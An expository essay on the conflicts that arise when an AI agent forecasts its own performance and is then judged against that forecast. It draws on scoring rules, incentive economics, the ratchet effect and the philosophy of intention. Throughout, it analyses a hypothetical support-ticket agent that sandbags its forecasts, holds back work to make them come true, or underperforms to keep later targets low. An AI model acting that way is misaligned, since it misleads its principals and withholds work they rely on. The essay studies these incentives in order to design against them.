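# Conflicts when an AI agent both forecasts outcomes and is judged on achieving them

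## When a forecast becomes the standard an agent is judged by

Organisations often ask whoever will do a piece of work to forecast how much they will get done, then judge them by comparing the result with the forecast. Companies do this with sales managers and whole divisions, governments do it with the agencies they fund, and a business can do it with a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. A forecaster ought to report what it expects, but someone whose pay depends on the comparison may do better by reporting a different number or producing a different result. Economists have studied the problem in company budgets and bonus plans, statisticians in the scoring of weather forecasts, and AI researchers in systems that make predictions for people to act on.

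Suppose a software agent handles customer-support requests (tickets). Working at its best, it closes between 60 and 100 tickets a week, depending only on how hard that week's tickets happen to be. Every whole number in that range is equally likely, so the average is 80. The agent can always close fewer by stopping early. On Monday the head of the support desk asks how many tickets it will close that week. The head of support uses the answer to plan how many human staff will come in to handle the rest, and on Friday grades the agent against that forecast.

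Economists would call the head of support the principal, the person or organisation that asks for the forecast, sets the reward and wants the outcome. The agent does the work. Its forecast is a statement of what will happen, either as a number ("80 tickets") or as a probability ("a 27% chance of at least 90"). The outcome is what actually happens, and the target is the level of performance against which the principal rewards or penalises the agent. The head of support could plan with the agent's forecast and take the target from another source. The conflict begins when the same number is used as both forecast and target.

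The reward may be a bonus or promotion for a person, and for a software agent it may be the score a developer trains it on or the track record a customer uses to decide whether to keep using it. Training on a score makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the agent has anything like a desire for it, so it helps to work out which behaviour a formula scores highest. We would still need evidence to know whether a particular person or program behaves that way.

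### Why principals ask

The most obvious reason to want a forecast is that it lets other people plan their work. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003), a study of company budgeting, describes a large beverage company whose regional vice-president of sales forecast far too little demand for a holiday quarter, so as to beat the forecast easily, and insisted that the figure was accurate. The operations staff believed it and planned around it, and the region ran out of the company's core product for the holiday season. The case is an anecdote, and Jensen doesn't name the company or give a figure for the loss, but it is easy to see how the forecast caused the shortage. A forecast of 60 from the ticket agent would cause the opposite problem, leaving the support desk with staff who have nothing to do. Seeing an agent's forecasts hold up also helps a principal judge how far to trust its word when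 deciding what to hand over next.

A principal may be tempted to use an agent's forecast as its target because good targets are hard to set. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011), in *Setting the Standards*, treat the difference between measured performance, P, and the standard, P0, as what the agent has added beyond what its basic pay should buy. Ideally, P0 is the performance that a normal level of effort would produce. A factory can estimate this by timing workers at their machines, but few other workplaces can, because the work varies too much or several people do it together. If several agents do the same job, the principal may instead compare them. When neither method is possible, according to Courty and colleagues, negotiating the standard with the agent may be the only method left, and it works only if the agent shares what it knows and the principal does not later raise the standard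 because of a good result.

### Four ways to reward the agent

Once the head of support has the agent's number, there are four basic ways to attach a reward to it.

1. Pay for meeting the forecast, for example with a bonus in every week when the agent closes at least as many tickets as it said it would. This invites a low forecast, since the agent is certain to reach 60 and has only about an even chance of reaching 80.
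2. Pay for the accuracy of the forecast, with a larger reward the closer the outcome comes to it. This invites the agent to hold the outcome to the forecast, say by announcing 60 and stopping at the sixtieth ticket.
3. Pay for the outcome alone, at a fixed sum per ticket. This invites carelessness about the forecast, because no forecast earns the agent more than any other.
4. Pay for accuracy and outcome together. Here everything depends on the formula, and above all on how much weight accuracy carries against tickets.

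Most of the bonus plans that Jensen criticises are complicated ways of paying managers for meeting a forecast. Under a common plan, a manager gets no bonus below about 80% of the budgeted figure, a rising bonus above that hurdle, and no further increase beyond about 120%. Managers can lower the hurdle by arguing for a lower budget. Jensen proposes a bonus that rises linearly with the outcome and does not depend on the budget. Managers then have no financial reason to hide what they know, and the company can go back to using budgets for planning.

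When pay rises in a straight line with results, the ticket agent earns the same whether it forecasts 80 or 95. This removes its incentive to lie but doesn't give it one to be accurate. Jensen relies on people to tell the truth when they gain nothing by lying. That is reasonable for many managers, though the forecast may also affect things that a bonus formula leaves out, such as next year's staff or equipment.

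*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) addresses the same gap in a mathematical setting. A decision-maker chooses an action after hearing what the forecaster expects from each option, and the forecaster's reward is the value of the result. Honest forecasts receive the highest possible reward, but some false ones receive just as much. The paper therefore adds a small reward for accuracy. If this reward exceeded the difference in expected value between two actions, the forecaster could gain by persuading the decision-maker to choose the worse action because its result was easier to predict. Similarly, closing one more ticket must always add more to the ticket agent's reward than any resulting loss of accuracy can subtract.

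### Scoring a forecast for accuracy

Rewarding accuracy requires a scoring formula, and a bad formula can corrupt the forecast even when the forecaster has no power over the event. Meteorologists encountered this problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), writing from the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who resorted to "hedging" or "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a scoring method that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and found one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

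Statisticians now call such a formula a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Brier's formula, the quadratic score, is the best known. For an event that either happens or does not, let f be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is (f − y)², and lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the penalty and changes nothing else.)

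Suppose the ticket agent always works at its best, and a colleague who isn't involved in the work must forecast whether it will close at least 90 tickets this week. Eleven of the 41 possible totals are 90 or more, so the colleague puts the probability at about 27%.

| Reported probability | Penalty if the agent closes 90 or more | Penalty if it closes fewer | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
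| 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An honest report always gives the lowest expected penalty. If the true probability is p and the report is f, the expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures how far the report is from the true probability, and it is zero when f equals p. The second term measures the uncertainty of the event itself. It does not depend on f, and it is largest when p is 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain.

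Small departures from such a formula can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities far from what they believe. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that applied the quadratic score each day and averaged it over the time a question stayed open. In one example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" within two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the entire score if the answer is "yes", but only two weeks out of 52 if it is "no". A high early forecast therefore gains a lot when it is right and loses little when it is wrong, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

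### The assumption of no influence

Even under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast is guaranteed the best expected score only if "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in a 1956 paper on the value of information, quoted by Boeken and colleagues. Weather forecasters meet it automatically. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work on these rules assumed this condition, and that it may fail for an AI system whose predictions people act on, such as one that forecasts share prices.

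The colleague cannot change p(1 − p), the uncertainty of the event, so the best option is to report p. The ticket agent, however, can change p itself. It can report a 0% chance of closing 90 tickets and then stop work at 89, which makes the forecast certain to come true and reduces the penalty to zero, compared with 0.20 for the most honest and best-informed observer. The quadratic score still rewards small gaps between forecast and outcome, but the agent can now close the gap by changing either one. Even a forecaster who does none of the work may change the outcome by announcing a forecast, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic service has predicted a jam there.

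In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) distinguished two problems. The 1956 problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual probabilities. The other was how to make a contractor, whose actions alone decide how a business does, work as hard as an owner would. McCarthy conjectured that the principal has to sell him the business, which is the extreme form of paying for the outcome alone, and saw that this fails when the contractor cannot afford the price. The ticket agent both forecasts and does the work, so a rule designed for the weatherman lets it hold back work, while one designed for the contractor gives it no reward for an accurate forecast.

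McCarthy also suspected that society often works better than such theory would predict, because people want to do what others expect of them, apart from any reward. Courty and colleagues grant a similar point to critics of principal-agent models. This is a fair objection to any claim that every agent will exploit every loophole, but it doesn't address which loopholes a formula creates.

### Neither ordinary error nor Goodhart's law

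An honest forecast is often wrong. If the ticket agent forecasts 80 and does its best, it falls short in nearly half of all weeks and lands about ten tickets above or below the forecast on average. A week with 67 closed tickets is therefore not suspicious. Distortion shows up as patterns over many weeks, such as results that nearly always beat the forecast or match it too closely to be chance. Even a lasting bias doesn't prove distortion, because an agent may sincerely misjudge its own abilities. A bias that shifts when the principal changes what the agent stands to gain from its forecast is better evidence.

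The conflict also resembles Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for a high score on it. The law concerns the gap between a measure and the goal behind it. For example, an agent judged by how many tickets it closes may close them without solving the customers' problems. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical work on how bad this can get when a system optimizes hard for the measure, which depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. As extreme gaps become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, optimizing harder for the measure first becomes useless and then does harm.

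A forecast can cause trouble even when the performance measure is sound. Suppose that every closed ticket is a customer's problem properly solved, so the count measures exactly what the head of support wants. An agent rewarded for meeting its forecast still gains by forecasting 60, because it supplies the number with which the principal compares the count. A better measure would not help. Murphy (2000), in *Performance standards in incentive contracts*, distinguishes the measure from the standard in executive pay. Murphy observes that research had concentrated on the measure and largely ignored the standard, which creates incentives of its own whenever the people in the plan can influence how the company sets it. Companies that took their standards from budgets or other internal figures had steadier bonus payouts than companies with external standards, and were more likely to smooth their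 reported earnings. The comparison does not prove that the standards caused the smoothing, since companies choose their own kind of standard, and Murphy finds that they tend to choose external ones when last year's performance is a poor guide to this year's.

US job-training programmes have set standards for similar work both by formula and by negotiation. According to Courty and colleagues, the Department of Labor set standards under the Job Training Partnership Act by taking the result of the training centre at the 25th percentile nationally and adjusting it for local conditions, so no single centre had much influence over its own standard. Under the Workforce Investment Act, which replaced that programme in 2000, states negotiated their targets with the department and with local areas. A negotiated target can reflect local knowledge that a national formula misses, but it can also depend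 on how well each side bargains.

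## Forecasts, intentions and promises about one's own performance

The question "How many tickets will you close this week?" can have three different honest answers. Suppose the support desk pays the ticket agent a bonus for closing 75 tickets and nothing for any ticket after that. The agent works at its best until it has earned the bonus, then stops. Suppose also that the head of support plans to change the bonus threshold, starting this week, to whatever number the agent forecasts.

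- **The result under best effort** is what the agent would close if it worked as well as it could all week. That averages 80.
- **The result under present incentives** is what it would close if the bonus line stayed at 75. It would stop at 75 in any week easy enough to get there, and close between 60 and 74 in the harder weeks. That averages about 72.
- **The result once the forecast has been announced** depends on the forecast. If the agent says 72, the line drops to 72, the agent stops there, and the average falls to about 70. The average falls short of every forecast above 60. If the agent says 60, it closes exactly 60.

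An agent that answers 60 is forecasting accurately, because it will close 60 tickets if it gives that answer, even though it may seem to be hiding what it can do. The chance of closing at least 90 tickets also differs, from 27% under best effort to zero under either version of the bonus plan. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, avoid the ambiguity by asking how long a software task would take at best effort, which may differ from the time the worker actually takes.

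### Forecast, intention, promise and goal

"I'll close 80" may express an intention rather than a forecast. In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) distinguishes estimates of the future from expressions of intention by how a speaker would justify them. Both can take the same grammatical form. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". The remark is a prediction if the student justifies it with evidence, such as having failed all the others, but an intention if the student gives a reason for failing, such as wanting to annoy their parents.

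Anscombe also compares the list a man takes shopping with the list a detective makes while following him. If the man comes home without something on his own list, he made a mistake in his shopping, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list. A forecast is like the detective's list, so when the ticket agent forecasts 80 and could close 95, it should close 95 and let the forecast be wrong. If it intended to close exactly 80, it would carry out that intention by stopping at the eightieth ticket. An agent that treated its forecasts as plans would therefore hold back work even if nobody rewarded it for accuracy.

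A promise gives someone else a claim on the result, so they can rightly complain if it doesn't come. A goal is a level to aim for, and the agent may be unlikely to reach it. For the same week, an agent working at its best could honestly aim for 95 tickets (which it would reach about 15% of the time), forecast 80, promise 60 and intend to keep working until Friday evening. These statements are consistent, but a head of support who mistook the goal for the forecast would bring in too few people.

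David Velleman, another philosopher, treats intentions as much more like forecasts. On his early account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes it, an intention is an expectation that makes itself true because the person wants it to come true. Someone who decides to go for a walk comes to expect a walk, and that expectation helps bring it about. The person has no evidence for the expectation before forming it, but has good evidence as soon as they hold it.

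Critics have found this too generous. Michael Bratman objected that if people tend to do whatever they expect to do, expecting to trip over a step should motivate them to trip. Paul Grice complained that beliefs formed without prior evidence amount to "licensed wishful thinking". Some intentions also seem to lack the matching belief. A forgetful person may intend to post the bills on the way to work without believing that it will happen. Defenders can reply that such a person intends only to try, though someone forgetful enough may not even expect to try.

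Velleman's idea of a self-fulfilling belief applies to some of the agent's forecasts, whether or not he is right about intentions in general. The ticket agent can make "I will work until Friday evening" or "I will close 60 tickets" true by acting on it. It can't do this with "I will close 100", because only one week in 41 is easy enough. If an agent makes only forecasts that it can be sure of fulfilling, its forecasts will all be low.

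### An agent that expects to fail

Suppose the agent says on Monday, "I will probably miss 75", and stops on Wednesday with 40 tickets closed. The forecast came true. But unless the agent knew something about that week's tickets, it had a 63% chance of reaching 75 at best effort, so the forecast was wrong as a statement about best effort. We can't tell from the result alone whether the agent meant to forecast what it would actually do or what it would achieve at best effort.

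Anscombe's question "Why?" helps distinguish a forecast from an intention. The answer "This week's tickets are unusually hard" gives evidence about the work. If the agent instead answers "The bonus isn't worth the trouble", it is giving a reason for stopping, so the Monday statement was an intention phrased as a forecast. The answer "I usually give up when I fall behind" is harder to classify. It is evidence that an observer could also use, but it concerns something the agent still has to decide.

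Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates the question of whether you will do something from the question of whether to do it. In one example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and told you that they will make you decide to take a walk at lunchtime. Even if you are sure they will succeed, the prediction won't get you walking, and at lunchtime you still have to decide to go. In the same way, if the ticket agent stops work on Wednesday, it does so because it decides to, not because it expected to give up. The agent can sensibly treat as settled only the things its efforts can't change, such as how hard the tickets are.

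This doesn't make it wrong to use a prediction when deciding. Hieronymi points out that a player who expects to lose anyway might throw the match to save strength. Under the bonus plan, an agent that can no longer reach 75 earns nothing by closing another ticket, so stopping is a sensible response to the plan. But the head of support still loses the benefit of every ticket the agent would have closed.

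Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on using predictions about oneself, but argues for a limit. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who expects to let slip a friend's secret eventually and so reveals it now, when doing so will make him popular. In another version, Pierre expects to blurt out the secret when it could do far more damage, so he reveals it early to people who will do little harm with it. White objects to the first version, in which Pierre profits from his own expected failure. Hieronymi adds that Pierre should not promise to keep the secret in the first place. By the same standard, a ticket agent that expects to give up should warn the head of support on Monday, so that a person can take over the queue, rather than treat the expectation as permission to stop.

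### Can an agent forecast a choice it is still making?

Some philosophers think an agent that is still deciding whether to do something should not assign a probability to doing it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this view, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes the weak thesis that the deciding agent gives none of its options a probability of zero or one from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all.

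Spohn's main argument for the strong thesis concerns betting. Rabinowicz reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. An agent's probability for an event is its betting rate, meaning the fair price of a bet on the event divided by the prize.
2. An agent that controls the event can take the bet and then make sure of winning.
3. Whether it should take the bet therefore depends on the net gain (the prize minus the price) and not on the betting rate.
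4. So it has no betting rate for its own act, and no probability for it either.

In Rabinowicz's example, an agent prefers option B to option A, but would choose A for a gain of more than 4. It will accept a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, because the gain is 5. It will refuse one that costs 4 and pays 6, because the gain is only 2, even though the ratio of price to prize is the same.

Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes the agent is certain it will do A after taking the bet, and the weak thesis forbids such certainty. He also offers a version without this assumption, but concludes that it shows only that bets are a poor way to measure probabilities when the offer of a bet changes the event. Hájek (2016) illustrates the point with an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Hájek is confident of falling asleep tonight, and would be much less confident if a million dollars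 depended on it, but that does not show that the original confidence did not exist.

Levi's argument starts from what rules of rational choice are for. In Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, it runs like this.

1. Rules of rational choice must sometimes rule out an option that is open to the agent.
2. An option is open only if the agent is not certain that it won't take it.
3. If the agent has probabilities for its options and bets by them, it must be certain of choosing one of the best. It would pay up to the full prize for a bet that it will do so, since it can take the bet, choose well and lose nothing.
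4. By premise 2, the worse options are then not open, and the rules have nothing to rule out.
5. That contradicts premise 1, so the agent should not assign such probabilities while it is deciding.

Hájek disputes nearly every step. A rational agent need not be certain that it is rational. Even if it were, it might need time to work out which option was best, and meanwhile the others would remain possible. And an agent can be certain that it won't do something it is able to do, as when someone choosing a wine is sure of not ordering a shot of petrol.

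Rabinowicz objects to premise 3. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Likewise, an agent with any doubt about doing A may be willing to do A and bet on A together, but not to take the bet by itself. Levi answers that the agent controls the combination, so there is no room for doubt. That defends the step, but the bet then shows what the agent would choose to do with the bet in hand, not how likely the act was before anyone offered it. Levi accepts that the conclusion holds only if probabilities and betting rates coincide.

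Spohn argues more simply that these probabilities are useless. An agent chooses by comparing what its options would lead to, and how likely it is to take each one doesn't affect the comparison. Rabinowicz answers that such probabilities do no harm and may save effort, since an unattractive option that the agent is unlikely to take deserves little thought. A more direct answer, when someone else has asked for the forecast, is that the person who asked, such as the head of support, can use the number even if the agent can't. Levi calls such probabilities useless for deliberation, but not incoherent.

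James Joyce, a decision theorist, goes further and argues that deliberation requires predictions about oneself. In his model, an agent grows more confident that it will decide on an act as the act comes to look better, and it has decided when it becomes certain. Like Velleman's intentions, these beliefs make themselves true, so the agent may set aside evidence about what it usually does. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi's side does not, but both think that an agent settles what to do by deciding, not by studying evidence about itself. This seems right about Joyce and Levi, though it may not end the wider dispute. Vavova, replying to Hájek in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), grants that some of the arguments fail but maintains that Hájek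 overlooks the best one.

### What to ask for

Suppose Spohn and Levi are right, and on Monday the ticket agent is still choosing between full effort and stopping at 60. The chance of closing at least 90 tickets is 27% with full effort and zero without it, so a forecast of 20% implies that the agent is about 75% likely to choose full effort. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis therefore covers every event whose probability depends on the choice, so the agent could give no overall forecast until it had decided. Whether or not the thesis is right, the agent could still give a best-effort forecast of 27%, because the thesis allows probabilities that are conditional on a choice.

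The restriction also lapses once the agent has decided, and on Levi's view it never applied to choices the agent will make later. An agent can't refuse to forecast Friday's total just because it will be free to stop on Thursday. Hájek argues that a deciding agent has better evidence than onlookers because it can notice its own leanings. Even if that is right, it wouldn't make self-forecasts trustworthy, because having the evidence doesn't give the agent a reason to report it. Joyce lets the agent disregard its track record while deciding, but the head of support has no such reason to disregard it. Liu and Price imagine a phone assistant that estimates its owner's choices from past purchases and restaurant bookings, and a support desk could similarly use the agent's results from earlier weeks to forecast later ones.

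Asking an agent to predict the result that will follow its announcement is also risky, because there may be no accurate answer. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that even full information about a free agent may not be enough to predict what it will do. For example, an agent set on closing one ticket fewer than it announces will make any forecast it announces wrong. More often there will be an accurate answer, and the later discussion of fixed points explains how to find it.

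The head of support should therefore decide what the number is for before asking. To staff the desk, they need the result that will follow the announcement. To decide whether the agent could handle a second queue, they need the best-effort result. To judge the bonus plan, they need both the best-effort result and the result under present incentives, since the difference between 80 and 72 is how many fewer tickets the agent closes each week because of the plan. Mixing these up can make an honest agent look unreliable. If it gives its best-effort average of 80 and the head of support compares that with what it closes under the bonus plan, it will seem overconfident by eight tickets a week. To get the best-effort result, the head of support can ask "If you worked at your best all week, how many tickets would you close on average?" instead of "What will you achieve?", which has more than one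 honest answer.

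## Why an agent understates what it can do

Suppose the head of support takes the ticket agent's forecast as the week's target and pays a $410 bonus if the agent reaches it. At best effort, the agent's weekly total is equally likely to be any whole number from 60 to 100 tickets, so an honest forecast would be the average, 80. Of the 41 possible totals, 21 are 80 or more, so with that forecast the agent would get the bonus in about 51% of weeks and earn $210 on average. If it forecast 60, it would earn the full $410 every week. For any forecast F in this range, the chance of getting the bonus is (101 − F)/41, so each ticket the agent takes off its forecast adds $10 to its average bonus.

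An agent sandbags when it deliberately forecasts less than it expects to achieve. With a single fixed bonus, the agent gains nothing by forecasting below 60, because at 60 it is already certain to earn the bonus. The common company plan, whose bonus stops rising at 120% of the target, rewards an even lower forecast. An agent that forecasts 50 reaches the cap at its sixtieth ticket, so it is certain to earn the largest bonus.

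Suppose the agent earns $10 for each ticket above its forecast and loses $10 for each ticket below it. If it expects to resolve 80 tickets, its expected pay is $10 × (80 − F), where F is its forecast. On average, an honest forecast of 80 earns nothing, a forecast of 60 earns $200, and a forecast of zero earns $800. The agent therefore maximizes its expected pay by giving the lowest forecast that the head of support will accept.

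Uncertainty matters more under the fixed bonus, where the agent forecasts low to protect itself against hard weeks. If it knew on Monday that it could close exactly 80 tickets, it could forecast 80 and still be sure of the bonus. If the reward were outcome minus forecast, the same agent would still gain $10 for every ticket it took off its forecast. But that reward also gives it a reason to keep working, because each extra ticket it closes adds $10 whatever it forecast. Under the fixed bonus, an agent with a target of 60 earns nothing more after the sixtieth ticket. If it stops there, the desk closes an average of 20 fewer tickets a week and also has no honest forecast.

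### When the principal marks the forecast up

If the agent forecasts 60 but keeps working after the sixtieth ticket, the head of support will soon notice that its results average 80 and may start adding 20 to its forecasts. An agent that expects this can forecast 40, which brings the target back to 60. If the head of support then adds 40, the agent can forecast 20. Jensen describes the same contest in companies, where managers understate what they can do and their superiors overstate it to compensate, until nobody has a reason to give an accurate estimate.

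An agent paid for beating its target may give the same forecast every week, whatever it expects to achieve. The head of support can't correct for this as they could if the agent took the same known amount off every forecast. Suppose the agent can look through the queue on Monday and see exactly how many tickets it could close that week, and the head of support pays $10 for each ticket above the target. If one forecast led to a target of 60 and another to a target of 80, the agent would earn $200 more by giving the first, in easy weeks as well as hard ones. It would therefore give that forecast every week. The head of support would learn nothing from it and might as well plan for 80 every time.

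The agent can still share some information credibly if the two sides want partly the same thing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a test of honesty in language models, takes its theory from the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed in 1982 that an informed party can then send believable messages, but only coarse ones. Suppose the agent wants a target five tickets below what it could close, and dislikes a target that is too low as much as one that is too high. The head of support wants a target equal to what the agent could close. The agent can then credibly say whether it could close more than about 90 tickets. If it could, the head of support sets a target of 95, the middle of that range, and otherwise sets 75. An agent that could close exactly 90 wants a target of 85, which is equally far from 75 and 95, and one that could close 95 prefers a target of 95 to 75, so neither gains by lying.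 If there were a third message, however, the agent would sometimes gain by understating what it could close.

An agent may also dislike lying or fear being caught. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies a sender who wants to exaggerate but is worse off for misreporting. The sender almost always inflates its claims, and at the top of the scale different senders make the same claim, so some information is lost no matter how much worse off lying makes them. An agent with a reason to understate would deflate its claims instead, and its forecasts would bunch at the bottom of the scale.

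To correct a biased forecast, the principal also needs to know what the agent stands to gain. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model of company earnings reports, summarised in Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015), investors cannot fully adjust for a manager's bias because they cannot see the manager's objective. A principal could instead pay experts to estimate what the agent can do. According to Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), a paper on how the Soviet Union paid its enterprises, planners typically needed teams of assessors for this, and the two sides still bickered over the standards.

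### The ratchet effect

The agent can also lower its target by doing less work. Suppose the head of support stops asking for forecasts and uses each week's result as the next week's target. The first target is 60, the tickets are easy, and the agent could close 95. If it does, it has only about a 15% chance of closing 95 again to win the second bonus. If it stops at 60, it is certain to win again. By leaving 35 tickets unclosed, it raises its expected bonuses over the two weeks from $470 to $820.

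This is the ratchet effect, in which an agent holds back now because good results raise later targets. Its results are held-back performance, meaning the agent deliberately keeps them below what its best effort would give. (AI researchers often call this "sandbagging" too, although it concerns the agent's actions, not its forecasts.) Weitzman separates the two problems in the same way. An enterprise may misrepresent what it can produce to get a lower target, or it may produce less than it could, given the target it has. A later paper by Weitzman, *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current results to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

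Setting a very high target can make matters worse. Suppose the first week's target is 95 and the agent sees that it can close at most 90. It will miss that week's bonus whatever it does, and closing 90 would leave it only a 27% chance of winning the next one, so it does best to stop at 60. Weitzman warned that overambitious targets might tempt Soviet enterprises to fail badly for this reason.

Workers described the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. In a study published in 1931, one told the researcher Mathewson that superiors come to expect whatever they find they can get, so the only protection is never to work at anything like full capacity. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) quotes this worker and estimates the lost output at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Until August 2016, supervisors in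 about half of CCU's sales units set their own salespeople's goals, and some raised goals after good months much more than others did. The company then moved everyone to a single published formula, which weakened the ratchet for some salespeople and strengthened it for others. On average, sales rose by 19% for each standard deviation decrease in ratcheting.

The new formula kept the ratchet. It based half of each monthly goal on sales in the same month a year earlier and half on the previous three months, so one extra sale still raised later goals by a total of one sale. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that ending the ratchet completely would raise sales by 34–39%. They treat this as an upper bound, because the company would have to promise credibly never to use past results. They also found that daily sales slowed as salespeople approached their monthly goals, and were 27% lower once they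 had passed 120% of the goal. This is weaker evidence, because the company paid no further commission beyond 125%, so salespeople had a reason to ease off even if their goals never changed.

### When holding back does not pay

Whether the ticket agent holds back depends on what else the desk pays for. In the two-week example, each extra ticket it closes in the first week lowers its expected second bonus by $10. If the desk also pays a flat $5 for every ticket closed, the agent still does better by stopping at 60, but at $15 a ticket it does better by closing all 95.

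Formal models of Soviet enterprises support a similarly qualified conclusion. Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, found that under the standard Soviet bonus scheme the ratchet typically, but not always, kept managers from producing at full capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, showed that managers hold back only under certain conditions when they earn a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. They also showed that planners can use the ratchet to make managers reveal how fast their average capacity is growing.

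In these models, the planner follows a fixed rule for updating targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic to assume that the planner makes no commitment and responds as it sees fit to what it learns. In their model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output, observes what the firm produces, and then sets new terms. If a highly productive firm reveals its productivity, the new terms leave it no profit. It can avoid this by producing only as much as a less productive firm would, but then it gives up some profit in the first period. The firm weighs that loss against the later profit it would protect.

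- **The firm hides** if the cost is lower than the profit it would keep when the planner has learned nothing from its output.
- **The firm reveals itself** if the cost is higher than the profit it would keep even when the planner is convinced that its productivity is low.
- **The firm sometimes does one and sometimes the other** if the cost falls between those two amounts.

In the paper's worked example, where costs rise with the square of output, a firm loses less relative to what it later gains by hiding a small productivity advantage than by hiding a large one. Suppose the bonus rate is the same in both periods and the firm values later profit as much as present profit. A firm twice as productive as the other type loses half as much by hiding as it later gains, while a firm only 25% more productive loses a fifth as much. The planner can often make hiding cost the firm more by offering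 a higher bonus rate in the first period.

When ability varies continuously, the planner learns even less. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved that if the planner can offer only short-term contracts, no first-period pay scheme will lead every agent to reveal its ability fully.

A principal that could bind itself would therefore do at least as well by promising in advance how it would use the results. Freixas and colleagues suggest that planners seldom do this because they can change their minds, their successors may not honour the promise, and a detailed long-term plan is expensive to write. A principal with many agents may have less need of a formal promise. In the model of *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), if a principal exploits one agent's openness, all future agents learn to hide their information, so the principal has a reason to keep its word.

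Competition for workers can have a similar effect, because a worker with other offers can leave when a firm raises its demands. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which workers held back substantially without competition and hardly at all with it.

A target may rise because the agent has become more capable, so a rising target alone doesn't show a ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect*, which analyses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised targets after good results, but that managers then saw their new targets as easier to reach. Because good results had not left the managers worse off, the paper rejects the ratchet effect for this group. The Chilean salespeople worked under different conditions, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The managers' result was stronger where long-term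 commitments were more credible, whereas CCU's supervisors could raise goals as they liked, in a market where salespeople had few comparable employers.

The ratchet effect also requires that next week's reward influence this week's behaviour. If a developer trains the ticket agent on each week's score separately, with no credit for its effect on the next week's target, training will not favour holding back to keep that target low.

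### Jensen's case for straight-line pay

Jensen's straight-line bonus is meant to remove these incentives. The argument for it has six steps.

1. Managers know things about their own operations that their superiors need for planning.
2. If a manager earns more when the target is lower, the manager has a reason to hide that knowledge.
3. If pay jumps at a threshold or stops rising at a cap, the manager also has a reason to shift results between periods. Someone just below the threshold will pull sales forward from next year, while someone who has no hope of reaching it, or has already reached the cap, will push them back.
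4. Superiors cannot easily catch this, because the managers have the knowledge needed to detect it.
5. These incentives come from the link between pay and the budget. A budget used only for planning would not create them.
6. If pay rises in a straight line with results and does not depend on the target, a manager gains nothing by lowering the target or by moving results from one year to another (apart from interest).

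For the same reason, promotions must not depend on the budget either. A smooth bonus curve is not enough, because a manager may still earn more by varying results from year to year. In Jensen's example, the bonus is $10,000 at 80% of budget, $12,000 at 100% and $20,000 at 120%. A manager who could meet the budget exactly every year would earn a bonus of $12,000 a year, but would average $15,000 by alternating between 80% and 120%.

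Jensen tends to treat making pay linear in results and making it independent of the target as one requirement, but they solve different problems. Linear pay removes the reason to bunch results at a threshold, while independence from the target removes the reason to forecast low. Paying the ticket agent its outcome minus its forecast is linear in results, yet it gives the agent the strongest reason of all to forecast low. A bonus for reaching 75, a threshold the agent cannot influence, gives it no reason to lie about its forecast, although the agent may stop working once it reaches 75.

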